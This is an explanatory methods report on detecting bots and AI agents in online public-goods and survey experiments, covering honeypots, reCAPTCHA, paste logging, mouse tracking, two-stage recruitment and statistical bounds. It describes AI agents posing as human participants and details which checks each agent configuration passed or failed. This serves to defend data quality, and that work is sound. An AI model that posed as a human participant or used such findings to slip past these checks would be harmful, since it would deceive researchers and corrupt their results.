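Roman and colleagues offer an alternative to setting a cutoff for each sign. Their latent-class model assumes that the sample is a mixture of two hidden groups and estimates the probability that each respondent belongs to each of them. It was built for questionnaires and works in four steps:

1. Describe how genuine respondents answer. Someone with strong nationalist views should agree with most of the statements on a nationalism scale, so the model predicts each answer from the respondent's underlying attitude.
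2. Describe how bots answer. Their answers to a question vary around an average for that question and don't depend on any attitude.
3. Give the model some clues about who belongs where. The more useful of two clues was how much a respondent's answers varied within a scale, since random answers vary more than consistent ones.
4. Estimate everything together. The calculation repeatedly guesses who is a bot, re-estimates the attitudes of the others and revises its guesses, until it settles on a probability for each person.

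In Roman and colleagues' simulations, the model correctly classified at least 96% of the bots and 97% of the humans in every setting. But the simulated bots answered completely at random, as the model assumes. With 200 respondents, half of them bots, and a complicated questionnaire, the calculation converged on an answer only 30% of the time.

The real data, from 395 MTurk workers who had answered questions about three political attitudes, were harder to classify. Roman and colleagues treated 159 of the workers as known bots because they shared an address or a location with someone else. The model flagged 113 of these supposed bots (71%) and missed 46. It cleared 225 of the other 236 workers (95%). The paper's discussion swaps the two percentages, but only this reading gives whole numbers of people.

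Those 159 were probably people, not programs. Roman and colleagues trace them to a "click farm" whose workers rushed through surveys in a foreign language, and the paper calls such people "bots" too. Some may have been honest people who shared an address. The 71% is therefore a sensitivity to careless answering, and Roman and colleagues say that no reasonable model can separate bots from careless people without strong assumptions.

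### Carrying the model over to game data

In a game, the conditional-cooperation line can take the place of the attitude. Suppose that humans give 0.8 times the others' previous average, with a typical error of 3 points, and that bots choose every amount from 0 to 20 equally often. For each record, the researcher calculates how probable its contributions are under each description, $L_H$ for a human and $L_B$ for a bot, and combines them with the bot share:

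$$P(\text{bot} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{\pi L_B}{\pi L_B + (1-\pi) L_H}.$$

The human description fits the invented conditional cooperator's record about 9,000 times better than the bot description does, while the bot description fits the random bot's record 2.6 million times better. The model can distinguish the two records, which the slope could not, because it also uses the distance between each contribution and the line. If 4% of participants were bots, the model would classify both records with near certainty.

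That certainty depends on assuming that every human is a conditional cooperator. If 5% of the humans are confused and also choose at random, the probability that the random record belongs to a bot falls from almost 100% to 45%. The model also needs a description of free riders, and adding one brings back the row-of-zeros problem. *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity* provides some of the groundwork. It gives each player a probability of being a free rider or a conditional cooperator, based on 100 simulated lines per player, but it does not include bots.

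The spread of a player's responses, the clue that worked best in questionnaires, also needs adapting. A conditional cooperator's contributions vary because the group's do, while a bot that always gives 10 doesn't vary at all. Spread around a line relating the player's contributions to the group's is therefore a better clue than raw spread, and very low spread deserves attention as well as high spread. The model also has to allow for group-mates influencing one another.

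Ten rounds may be too few for reliable results. Roman and colleagues cite simulations by Jin and colleagues in which a similar model classified 83% of respondents correctly from 10 questions and 95% from 20. Those simulations tested for random responders, the easiest kind to find. To detect AI agents, the researcher would need to describe how current AI models play that particular game, and an agent that follows its group as people do would still be classed as human.

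### Which tests have evidence from games

None of these studies measured a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate in a cooperation game that people and undeclared bots played together. Some of the tests are based on data from games, while others come from surveys or attention tasks.

| Test | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Slope, spread, decline, last round | Cooperation games, with people and language models playing separately |
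| Test rounds | Games with changed payoffs, played by language models only |
| Decision times | A survey and attention tasks |
| Matching sequences | A number-choosing game for people, with no known bots |
| Shared addresses | Surveys, with no independent proof of who was a bot |
| Latent-class models | Simulations and one attitude survey |

The language models in these games received the rules as text, so even the first two rows are indirect evidence about agents that operate a browser.

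Researchers could close part of this gap by running the slope and repetition tests on Shirado and Christakis's public records, in which the bots are known. This would show how many people each test wrongly flags as bots in a real online game. It would be less informative about sensitivity, because those bots followed simple rules and AI agents may not.

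## Checks built into the experiment

Tests on recorded decisions can't protect participants who have already played with a bot. A check that runs before the software forms groups can keep the bot out of the game. It also lets researchers use evidence that the contribution data don't include, such as mouse movements or answers to open questions.

| Check | How it works | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
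| CAPTCHA | The participant ticks a box or solves a small puzzle | Programs that can't complete it |
| Traffic scoring | A service such as Cloudflare or Google's reCAPTCHA v3 rates the visitor's browser and past activity | Suspicious browsers and connections |
| Honeypot | The page contains an item or instruction that people can't see but software may read and act on | Agents, and some people who pass the page to a chatbot |
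| Event logging | The software records pasting, clicks and mouse movements | Text that nobody typed and clicks that no hand made |
| Visual-illusion item | The participant judges a picture that resembles a famous illusion but isn't one | Models that answer from the resemblance |
| Comprehension test | The participant answers questions about the rules | Simple scripts and people who haven't understood |
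| Open-text question | The participant writes an answer | Language-model text and identical answers from several accounts |
| Live chat | Players write to one another or to the researcher | Odd or generated replies |
| Identity check | The platform asks for an identity document | Invented people and some duplicate accounts |
| Supervised session | The researcher watches by video | Whether a person is present and playing |

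### Nine agents and sixteen checks

In a test published in September 2026, Rilla and colleagues built 16 pass-or-fail checks and two timing measures into the oTree survey described earlier. The nine agent configurations completed 360 runs, and the team compared them with 3,242 people who had taken the survey on Prolific.

All nine configurations failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all of them. The table shows the published failure rates converted to numbers of runs.

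| Check | Runs caught, out of 360 | Configurations caught every time |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible checkbox | 212 (59%) | 1 |
| Hidden instruction in a tiny box | 200 (56%) | 5 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 score of 0.5 or less | 123 (34%) | 2 |
| Logging of paste attempts | 80 (22%) | 2 |
| Visual-illusion item | 50 (14%) | 0 |
| Question about AI use | 20 (6%) | 0 |
| Five other hidden instructions, together | 1 | 0 |
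| Logging of right-clicks | 1 | 0 |
| Cloudflare; logging of copying, dragging and dropping | 0 | 0 |

The invisible checkbox caught the most runs, but its success varied widely by agent. Browser Use ticked it every time, but GPT Agent ticked it once in 40 runs. Asking about AI use worked mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which disclosed it in 16 of the 20 cases.

Three of these checks together caught all 360 runs. The five configurations built on a freely available browser framework always followed the hidden instruction in the tiny box. reCAPTCHA always flagged Browser Use and Manus, and paste logging always caught Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent. But nobody could have picked these three checks in advance, and the next generation of agents may fail different checks.

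The perfect result also depends on treating a single failed check as proof that a participant is a bot. To protect people who fail one check by accident, a researcher might exclude only participants who fail at least two of the three. That rule would catch only 43 of the 360 runs (12%), because the agents failed different checks. The alternative is to use checks that almost no human fails, but the paper gives failure rates only for the agents, not for the 3,242 people.

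Cloudflare caught none of the agents in the main test, partly because of how the team chose them. One agent never entered the main test because it could not get past Cloudflare in the pilot. Another piloted agent refused to complete the survey on ethical grounds.

### Why written answers stood out

Rilla and colleagues also measured how far the average agent answer was from the average human answer. For a written answer, they used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. For answers on a scale or completion times, there was only one number. They then calculated

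$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(\mu_{H,j}-\mu_{A,j})^2}{\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\mu_{H,j}$ and $\mu_{A,j}$ are the human and agent averages of the *j*-th number, $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation and *d* is how many numbers there are.

Written answers separated agents from people best. The median distance was 21.1 for agents built only from freely available parts, 16.9 for those that combined a commercial model with a free framework, and 16.0 for fully commercial agents. The agents were much closer to people in their timing and scale ratings.

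The formula exaggerates this advantage, because it adds up differences in 1,024 numbers for a text and in only one for a completion time. An agent whose completion time differed from people's by two standard deviations would score 2, while forty human answers picked at random would score about 5 on a text question. The agents' scores of 16 to 21 are well above that, so the difference in their writing is real, but it is only about half to two thirds of a standard deviation per number.

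The distances also compare averages, so they don't show how often a researcher would classify a single answer correctly, which is what matters when deciding whether to admit a participant to a game.

### What a completed survey costs

| Configuration | Cost per completed survey |
|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2, Ministral 3 or Qwen 3 Coder on a desktop computer | Electricity only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.04 |
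| Browser Use | $0.05 |
| Perplexity Comet | $0.50 |
| GPT Agent | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | $0.60 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | $1.81 |

These figures exclude hardware and setup time. The human participants received £0.75, or about a dollar, so only Manus would have cost more to run than the survey paid. Cooperation games often pay more, so running costs are unlikely to deter people from using agents in them.

### Checks in a study with real participants

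In an ordinary study, the researcher can see how many participants each check flags but not how many agents it misses. Counting those requires a test with known agents. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a Prolific study of their own in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, an earlier version of the framework paper.

In the pilot, the researchers only recorded copying and pasting on a page with an open question, and 45% of participants did one or both. For the main study, they blocked copying and pasting, kept recording attempts, and added three other checks.

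| Check in the main study | Participants flagged |
|---|---|
| Visible reCAPTCHA at the start and in the middle | 0.2% |
| Hidden text asking for the word "hazelnut" | 1.6% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 score below 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Attempt to copy or paste | 4.7% |

Between 4.7% and 9.2% of participants therefore failed at least one check. The drop from 45% to 4.7% may not be due to blocking, because the team changed several things at once. They presented the case as an illustration, not an experiment.

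The checks mostly flagged different people. Sixteen participants wrote "hazelnut", which implies a sample of about 1,000, of whom about 27 had a low reCAPTCHA score. Only two people were in both groups, and the overlap would have been much larger if both checks had been good at finding the same bots. The honeypot may have caught people who used a chatbot in an ordinary browser, which traffic scoring is unlikely to flag. Many of the low scores may also have belonged to genuine participants.

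The team also detected a few participants only by reading their answers, which were identical and nonsensical. These participants had passed the honeypot, had perfect reCAPTCHA scores and had not tried to copy or paste.

### Mouse movements

When a person clicks a button, the browser records the small cursor movements that lead up to the click. Software that controls a browser may produce different movements. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference is enough to identify an agent in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* They used recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out ten web tasks, and simulated data for older bots.

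Of four detectors trained only to separate people from older bots, three classed between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the team added agents as a third category, three types of detector identified every agent session in each of ten repetitions. These detectors also identified every agent session when the team tried four ways of disguising the mouse movements.

Two measurements were enough to find all the agents: how often the browser recorded a mouse movement, and how much click length varied. Measurements meant to capture pauses while a language model reasons were unnecessary. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their detector detects the tool controlling the browser, not the model's reasoning.

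The agents in this benchmark all used the same model and automation tool. The team expects similar tools to leave the same traces but hasn't tested this, and agents that control a computer in other ways would probably need a different detector. Each repetition tested the detector on only about 154 agent sessions it had not seen in training, so its true success rate could be as low as 97.6%.

The human recordings are a bigger limitation for cooperation games, because they come from people solving CAPTCHAs that take a lot of mouse movement. A player in a public goods game can type a number and press a button, or play on a phone with no mouse. Choudhary and colleagues checked that their result didn't depend on typing or scrolling, which the CAPTCHA recordings lacked. But we can't tell from these data how often the detector would mistake a player who hardly moves the mouse for an agent.

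### Prolific's checker and its guarantee

Prolific sells access to participants and offers its own detector, the bot authenticity check, to researchers who recruit through it. In the company's test, described earlier, the check flagged all 125 agent surveys and none of the 124 human ones. Gordon compared it with six other methods in the same survey. The last two columns of the table show his results applied to 1,000 participants, 40 of whom are agents.

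| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Agents flagged, of 40 | Humans flagged, of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% | 40 | 0 |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 38 | 38 |
| reCAPTCHA with a threshold of 0.9 | 96% | 7% | 38 | 67 |
| Three visual-illusion tasks | 100% | 29% | 40 | 278 |
| Two questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 19 | 298 |
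| Four attention checks | 32% | 14% | 13 | 134 |
| Two pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% | 12 | 144 |

Mouse tracking correctly classified 95% of the participants in Gordon's test, where half were agents. If 4% of participants were bots, half of the accounts it flagged would belong to people. The visual-illusion tasks caught every agent but would have excluded more than a quarter of the people. Rilla and colleagues used a much easier item, a drawing of a duck that resembles the duck-rabbit picture, and it caught the bot in only 14% of their runs.

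reCAPTCHA results depend heavily on the threshold. Gordon's threshold of 0.9 caught nearly all of his agents, while Rilla and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 caught a third of theirs. The agents differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Gordon also warns that mouse-tracking cut-offs probably need recalibrating for each survey.

Ordinary attention checks did poorly because language models are good at following simple instructions, as Westwood's program had already shown in 2025.

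Prolific says its check combines more than 20 signals. It withholds some of the components and thresholds because fraudsters could use them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the perfect score harder for outsiders to verify.

Under its 100% Human Guarantee, Prolific credits researchers with double the cost of a submission only if its own bot check rates that submission as "low authenticity". It accepts no other evidence, such as a failed honeypot or a researcher's own suspicion. Researchers therefore receive nothing for agents that get past the bot check, although Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advertises twice the money back "for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss". The guarantee is useful compensation for the agents Prolific detects, but it provides no evidence about how many Prolific misses.

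The guarantee covers only studies that use Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia or Prolific's own Task Builder, because the bot check doesn't support other platforms. Live games built in oTree therefore can't use the check or qualify for the guarantee. Researchers can partly work around this by putting the check into a short Qualtrics survey and recruiting players from the people who pass. Prolific advises against using the check in studies where participants need assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag them.

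### Recruiting in two stages

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared answers from online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory. They found high data quality on some platforms but not on others. They propose that researchers first recruit broadly for a short baseline study containing the quality checks, then invite only those who did well back for the main study. Ng (2025) and WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* also recommend this kind of design.

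The companion website, Survey Data Quality Lab, lists checks that a baseline study could include. They cover three problems:

- **Inattention:** participants follow simple instructions and type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video.
- **AI use:** the software checks whether participants typed their open answers at a plausible speed, scores the text with an AI detector and records a reCAPTCHA score.
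- **Several accounts per person:** the software looks for shared network addresses, locations and device fingerprints. A device fingerprint is a combination of technical details that identifies one computer even if its network address changes.

If the baseline checks have sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the bot share among the people who pass is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

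The table starts from a bot share of 4% and shows what this means for a game with groups of four.

| Checks in the baseline study | Bot share among those invited | Groups with at least one bot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 15.1% |
| Attention checks as in Gordon's test (32% caught, 14% of humans flagged) | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| 60% caught, 5% of humans flagged | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 95% caught, 5% of humans flagged | 0.2% | 0.9% |

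The success of two-stage recruitment therefore depends on how well the first-stage checks work. With attention checks alone, the researcher would lose more than one in seven participants, and the number of affected groups would hardly change.

The method suits group games particularly well. The baseline study is an individual task, so a bot in it affects nobody else. Mistakes also do less harm, because a researcher can screen out a doubtful participant without breaking up a group. The researcher also knows who is eligible and can invite everyone for the same hour, which shortens the wait for group-mates.

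Recruiting only people who pass several checks in a baseline study and return on another day can bias the sample. These people are probably more careful and more experienced than the average participant, and they may cooperate more or less. Researchers can measure part of this difference by having everyone in the baseline study make one dictator-game decision, then comparing those who passed with those who didn't. That decision should never count towards passing, because researchers would then be selecting people on the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

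Passing the baseline study doesn't guarantee that the same person will be at the computer on the day of the game, so a few unobtrusive checks, such as traffic scoring and event logging, are worth repeating then.

### Checking the person

Identity checks work best against fake accounts. Prolific checks participants when they sign up, while they use the site and during studies. The company considers verified people who use ChatGPT to answer open questions a far more common problem than AI agents. Identity checks don't prevent that use of ChatGPT, and they can't show that the account's owner is the one playing.

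A supervised session can show this. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, and they name privacy as the main concern. Supervision is the only check in this section that would also deal with a player who asks a chatbot what to contribute, provided the researcher can see what the player is doing. It is also the most expensive check, and it removes much of the reason for running a study online.

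Supervision can change behaviour too. People may contribute more when a researcher is watching, and players lose their anonymity when they see one another's faces. Researchers can reduce these problems by hiding players from one another and using the same arrangement in every condition. In a large study, it may make more sense to supervise a random subset of sessions and compare them with the rest. A big difference could come from bots, chatbot advice or being watched, while similar results would suggest that none of the three matters much.

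### Fitting the checks into a live game

Most of these checks come from surveys, and some are hard to apply in a game where players only enter numbers. They fit most naturally before the waiting room, while each participant reads the instructions alone.

Researchers can use a comprehension test to screen participants before they join a group. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran a live centipede game in oTree with 326 people from Prolific. In this game, two players take turns choosing either to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing sum. Only participants who passed a test on the rules joined a group. The team also disabled text selection, copying and pasting on every page.

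Saponara and colleagues judge the comprehension test to be "a major barrier for autonomous bots", but they don't report how many bots it stopped. Their claim is plausible for scripts that click at random but much less so for AI agents, since the chatbots that Gordon and colleagues tested did better than people on nearly every measure in their survey. The team acknowledges that participants who ask a chatbot for advice on a second device are much harder to detect.

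Comprehension tests also exclude some people. In a market experiment with 296 Prolific participants in July 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *Creative destruction*) asked everyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong to leave, which removed 9.7% of potential participants. A test that covers only rules shared by all conditions can come before random assignment, where exclusions can't make the conditions unequal. Questions about the treatment itself have to come after assignment, when it is safer to explain the treatment again to participants who answer wrongly than to exclude them.

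*One open question* in the individual stage gives the researcher text to examine. It could ask participants to describe a situation in which they had to rely on other people, but it shouldn't ask how they plan to play, because writing down a plan could change their decisions. Groups form within minutes, so a researcher can't read every answer before then, but software can reject an answer that is identical to an earlier one. The researcher can read the rest during the analysis.

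*Live chat* also produces text, but it changes the game because communication usually raises contributions. Players are also poor at spotting bots. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, participants read hidden bots' messages and chose the bots almost as often as they chose people. Chat is therefore a good source of evidence in experiments that already include communication, but detecting bots is a poor reason to add it to others.

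*Time limits* mainly protect groups from people who walk away, since most agents can probably enter a number in time. A practice round played alone under the real time limit shows who can keep up before anyone depends on them.

More checks increase the number of people wrongly excluded. If each of five independent checks flags 4% of humans, 18% of humans will fail at least one. Visible checks may also make participants suspect bots, so traffic scoring, honeypots and event logging are better than puzzles where they work about as well. Honeypots need testing with a screen reader, which may read the hidden item aloud to a blind participant.

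When a participant fails a check with a high false-positive rate, the software can group them with others who failed instead of removing them. They still play and earn money but can't affect anyone who passed. The researcher can decide before the study whether to analyse these groups separately.

Such measures may flag few participants in a real game. Ferraz and Houf used comprehension questions and a CAPTCHA in their auction study, *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, which also appeared as *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026). They excluded one of 1,396 participants for signs of automated responding. This fits the low estimates for Prolific, but it can't show whether other agents got through.

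To learn that, a researcher has to test the checks on known cases. They can run several current agents through the individual stage of their own experiment and ask volunteers to complete the same pages under supervision. The test needs enough volunteers to estimate how often the checks flag humans. If 60 people take part and the checks flag none, the true false-positive rate could still be 5%. In a sample of 1,000 participants, 4% of them bots, that rate would mean excluding 48 humans to catch at most 40 bots.

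## What to do with suspected bots in the analysis

A check that catches nearly every bot can still produce a list of flagged players who are mostly people. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 players are bots, and that the check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 bots and 49.5 of the 990 humans, so only 16% of the flagged players are bots. With a bot share π, a sensitivity *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, the probability that a flagged player is a bot is

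$$P(\text{bot} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Bot share | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 62% |
| 4% | 44% | 87% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% |
| 40% | 93% | 99% |

The 0.6% is the share of genuine submissions that Prolific wrongly flags, according to its *What are authenticity checks?* It comes from the company's test of its check on written answers, which can't be used on a game where players only enter numbers. An older Prolific help page told researchers that a flag from this check is "almost always correct", because 98.7% of the flags in the test were right. That percentage depends on how much AI text the test contained. With a false-positive rate of 0.6%, a check can reach 98.7% only if at least about 31% of the tested answers came from AI. In a study where 1% of answers came from AI, about 62% of the check's flags would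 be right, even if it caught 95% of the AI answers.

Checks on written answers do much worse against agents that imitate a particular person. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents fill in whole surveys in the style of real respondents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of humans, their detector caught 28% of these agents, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. In a sample of 1,000 with 40 such agents, their detector would flag 11 agents and 48 humans.

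Requiring two failed checks makes a flag more reliable. If 1% of players are bots and two independent checks each have a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a player who fails both has a 78% chance of being a bot. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in their rebuttal to Webb and Tangney, exclude people only if they fail more than one attention check, because attentive people sometimes miss one. But real agents don't fail checks independently. In the test by Rilla and colleagues, a rule that required two failures out of three caught only 12% of the agent runs.

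### Unfair exclusion and refused payment

A person who is wrongly flagged can lose their pay and their access to other studies. Prolific tells participants that a flag is a signal for the researcher to review. The participant gets a warning, and repeated flags can lead to a temporary restriction that the support team can't lift. If the researcher rejects their work, the participant has to write to the researcher before opening a dispute. Rilla and colleagues warn that genuine participants who are repeatedly misclassified may lose trust in research and put less effort into later studies.

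Researchers can avoid much of this harm by deciding separately whether to exclude a player's data and whether to pay that player. In the example with a bot share of 1%, the check flags 59 players. If each has earned $6.69, the average in Arechar and colleagues' online games, paying all of them costs about $395, of which $64 goes to bots. Refusing to pay them would deny $331 to about 50 people who did the work.

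Paying everyone rewards the owners of bots, who already run little risk of losing their money. Refusing payment makes sense when the evidence is hard to explain in any other way, for example when several accounts submit the same long written answer. Even then, the researcher should first ask the participant for an explanation. Northeastern University's *New Guidance* (2026) notes that fraudulent responses complicate compensation, so it helps to state in the consent form which behaviour leads to non-payment.

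### Exclusions that depend on the treatment

Removing suspected bots can bias a treatment effect even when the sample contains no bots. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people play without punishment and 100 play with it. Without punishment, 20 people always give 0 and the other 80 give 10 points on average. The threat of punishment makes 15 of the 20 people who would otherwise free ride follow their group instead, and these 15 give 6 points on average. The researcher then removes everyone who never responds to others, believing that they are bots.

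| | Control | Punishment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who always give 0 | 20 | 5 | |
| Average of all 100 people | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 |
| Average after applying the rule | 10.0 | 9.4 | −0.6 |

The rule removes 20 real free riders from the control condition and only 5 from the punishment condition. Free riders who began contributing under punishment stay in the data and lower that condition's average, while the rule has excluded their counterparts in the control condition. The researcher would therefore report that punishment lowered contributions when it actually raised them.

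Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the general problem. Random assignment makes the two conditions comparable, but if the researcher then selects people by something the treatment could have changed, the people left in one condition may differ from those left in the other. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, about a quarter dropped cases on this basis.

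Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the bias in an experiment on MTurk. Some participants read that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split the sample by how close participants felt to the judge's politics, as measured after the treatment. Support appeared to rise by 0.26 points among those who felt close and to fall by 0.46 among the rest.

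Their second example is closer to a public goods game. Groups of citizens contributed to a common pot, and a player acting as the authority could penalise those who didn't. The original researchers had excluded cases in which the authority targeted a contributor although someone else had given nothing, a choice that looks like a misunderstanding of the game. When Montgomery and colleagues put all the data back, one treatment effect grew from −0.66 to −1.06, and another was no longer significant at the 10% level. Dropping groups because a member played "like a bot" is the same kind of exclusion.

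Excluding players based on checks made after random assignment can bias the comparison between conditions, even if the same number are flagged in each, because different kinds of people may fail in each. Montgomery and colleagues recommend running attention checks before assignment, and the same reasoning applies to bot checks. Excluding players who fail these earlier checks changes which people the study describes but leaves the conditions comparable. Network addresses and device details collected after assignment are less risky grounds for exclusion than contributions or decision times, because the treatment can hardly change them.

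Dropout can unbalance the conditions even if the researcher excludes no one. *Trimming bounds*, which the economist Lee published in 2009, show how much this could change the estimated effect. Suppose that 90 of 100 people finish the control condition and give 8 points on average, while 75 of 100 finish the treatment condition and give 10. The researcher removes 15 people from the control condition and calculates the effect twice, once without the 15 who gave most and once without the 15 who gave least. If the 15 highest contributions are all 20 and the 15 lowest are all 0, the control average is 5.6 in the first case and 9.6 in the second, so the effect is between 0.4 and 4.4 points.

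This range applies to people who would have finished the study in either condition. It assumes that the treatment does not make some people more likely to quit and others less likely. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a range of this kind alongside its main results. The range accounts only for dropout, so any bots that finish the study remain in the data.

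### Groups that contain a bot

In a repeated game, deleting a bot's data leaves in the decisions of the people who reacted to it. The model from the section on repeated rounds illustrates this with 10% of players as bots that always give 10. Without bots, the average in round 10 would be 3.9 points.

| Analysis | Average in round 10 | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 5.4 | 100% |
| Delete only the bots | 4.9 | 100% |
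| Drop every group that contains a bot | 3.9 | 66% |

Dropping whole groups gives the right answer here because the calculation assumes that the researcher can identify every bot. If 4% of participants are bots and the check has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the researcher would drop 30% of the groups, although only 15% contain a bot. Fewer than 1% of the remaining groups would contain one. The main drawback is therefore a smaller sample, provided that the check ran before assignment.

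If researchers flag bots by their contributions, dropping whole groups makes exclusion bias worse. In a sample with no bots where 20% of people always give 0, a rule against players who never respond to others' contributions would flag at least one member in 59% of groups of four. The remaining groups would contain no free riders, so cooperation would look far higher and more stable than it was in the full sample.

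Keeping all accounts in the analysis preserves random assignment and requires no decision about which ones are bots. The estimate then describes every account that took part, including bots, and reflects any effect the bots had on their group-mates. This is a sensible main analysis on a platform where bots are rare.

First-round decisions are useful because no bot can have influenced anyone yet, so excluding the bots' decisions corrects the data for that round. This does not hold if players can chat before the first decision, or for the first round of a second game or second half.

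Round 1 data leave out much of what a repeated game measures, including the decline in contributions and the response to other players. A punishment treatment can affect round 1 only through what people expect. An effect that appears only in later rounds could come from bots or from ordinary learning.

Researchers can also use the flags to check whether bots influenced people. If a check ran before the software formed groups at random, researchers can compare unflagged players who had a flagged group-mate with those who had none, because the assignment was random. A clear difference suggests that the flagged players affected their groups, though flagged humans may play unusually too. A small study will probably have too few groups with a flagged player to detect anything but a large influence.

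### Bounds on the human effect

Excluding suspected bots requires a decision about each player, but a researcher can also calculate how much bots could have changed the result without identifying any of them. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) shows that an analyst can do this knowing only the largest plausible share of bad data.

Take a one-shot game with contributions from 0 to 20, an observed effect of 2.4 points, and at most 10% bots in each condition. Solving the mixture formula for the human effect gives

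$$\tau_H = \frac{\text{observed effect} - \pi\,\tau_B}{1-\pi}.$$

The treatment can change a bot's contribution by at most 20 points in either direction, so $\tau_B$ lies between −20 and 20. With a bot share of 10%, the human effect lies between (2.4 − 2)/0.9 = 0.44 and (2.4 + 2)/0.9 = 4.89. Smaller bot shares give ranges inside this one, so the effect on humans must be positive for any bot share up to 10%, whatever the bots did. At a bot share of 12%, the lower end reaches zero and this conclusion no longer holds.

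Calculating both ends matters because contamination can bias results in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of submissions shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the mixture formula predicts if AI answers ignore the treatment. Another simulation they cite projected that 4.4% contamination would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

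The range from 0.44 to 4.89 doesn't account for sampling error. If the observed effect has a standard error of 0.6, which is typical with 200 people per condition, applying the formula to both ends of its 95% confidence interval gives a range from −0.9 to 6.2. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but the range would not become narrower than 0.44 to 4.89.

Horowitz and Manski also show how to use the observed data to narrow the range. If 10% of a condition's contributions come from bots, the average human contribution can't be lower than the average left after removing the highest 10%, or higher than the average left after removing the lowest 10%. This helps little in public goods games because many people give 0 or 20. If at least 10% of the contributions in each condition are 0 and at least 10% are 20, the range stays the same.

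Evidence about how bots behave can narrow the range much more. Suppose a researcher runs several current agents through the study and finds that the treatment never changes their contributions by more than 5 points. With a bot share of 10%, the human effect then lies between 2.1 and 3.2. This range is valid only if the bots in the sample behave like the tested agents, so the researcher should report the wider range as well.

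The bound fails if the share of bots in any one condition exceeds the cap the researcher assumed. Suppose that 10% of the whole sample are bots, but all of them are in the treatment condition, where they make up 20%. If humans give 8 points in both conditions and the bots give 20, the treatment average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4. The observed effect is 2.4 points, but the true effect is zero, which lies outside the range of 0.44 to 4.89 calculated with a 10% cap. The cap therefore has to apply to each condition separately. Unequal shares below the cap are not a problem, because the range already covers them.

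**Interference.** The bound can also fail in repeated group games. In the model, when 10% of players are bots, the average in round 10 is 2.6 if the bots always give 0 and 8.2 if they always give 20. If a treatment has no effect on humans but switches the bots from giving 0 to giving 20, the observed effect is 5.6 points. The formula would place the human effect between 4.0 and 8.4, although the true effect is zero.

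A safer calculation treats every group that contains a bot as bad data, so the formula uses the share of groups with at least one bot instead of the bot share. The table shows both calculations for an observed effect of 2.4 points.

| Largest bot share | One-shot game | Repeated game in fixed groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 to 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| 4% | 1.7 to 3.3 | −0.7 to 6.4 |
| 10% | 0.4 to 4.9 | −6.8 to 14.1 |

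At a bot share of 4%, a 2.4-point effect is safely positive in a one-shot game but not in a repeated one. The wide ranges are worst cases, in which the treatment moves the average of every affected group by the full 20 points. They assume that the software formed the groups at random and that the groups stayed together. If players change groups every round, one bot can affect a whole session, so the calculation has to use sessions instead of groups.

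### What to fix in advance and what to report

In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin recommends that researchers report sensitivity analyses for AI contamination and follow a minimum reporting checklist. For a cooperation experiment, the checklist could look like this:

| | Fix before collecting data | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | The checks, their cut-offs, when they run and how many failures lead to exclusion | Players flagged by each check in each condition |
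| Bot share | The largest plausible share in any condition | The estimated share and the assumed error rates |
| Groups | What happens to a group with a flagged member | Affected groups in each condition |
| Results | Which sample the main analysis uses | Results with and without exclusions, first-round results and bounds |
| Replacement decisions | The rule the software follows when a player leaves | The groups and rounds in which it made decisions |

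Fixing the main analysis in advance matters because different samples often give somewhat different results, and a researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the most attractive one. If the results with and without exclusions agree, the flagged players made little difference. Undetected bots could still have affected the results, so the report should also include the bounds.
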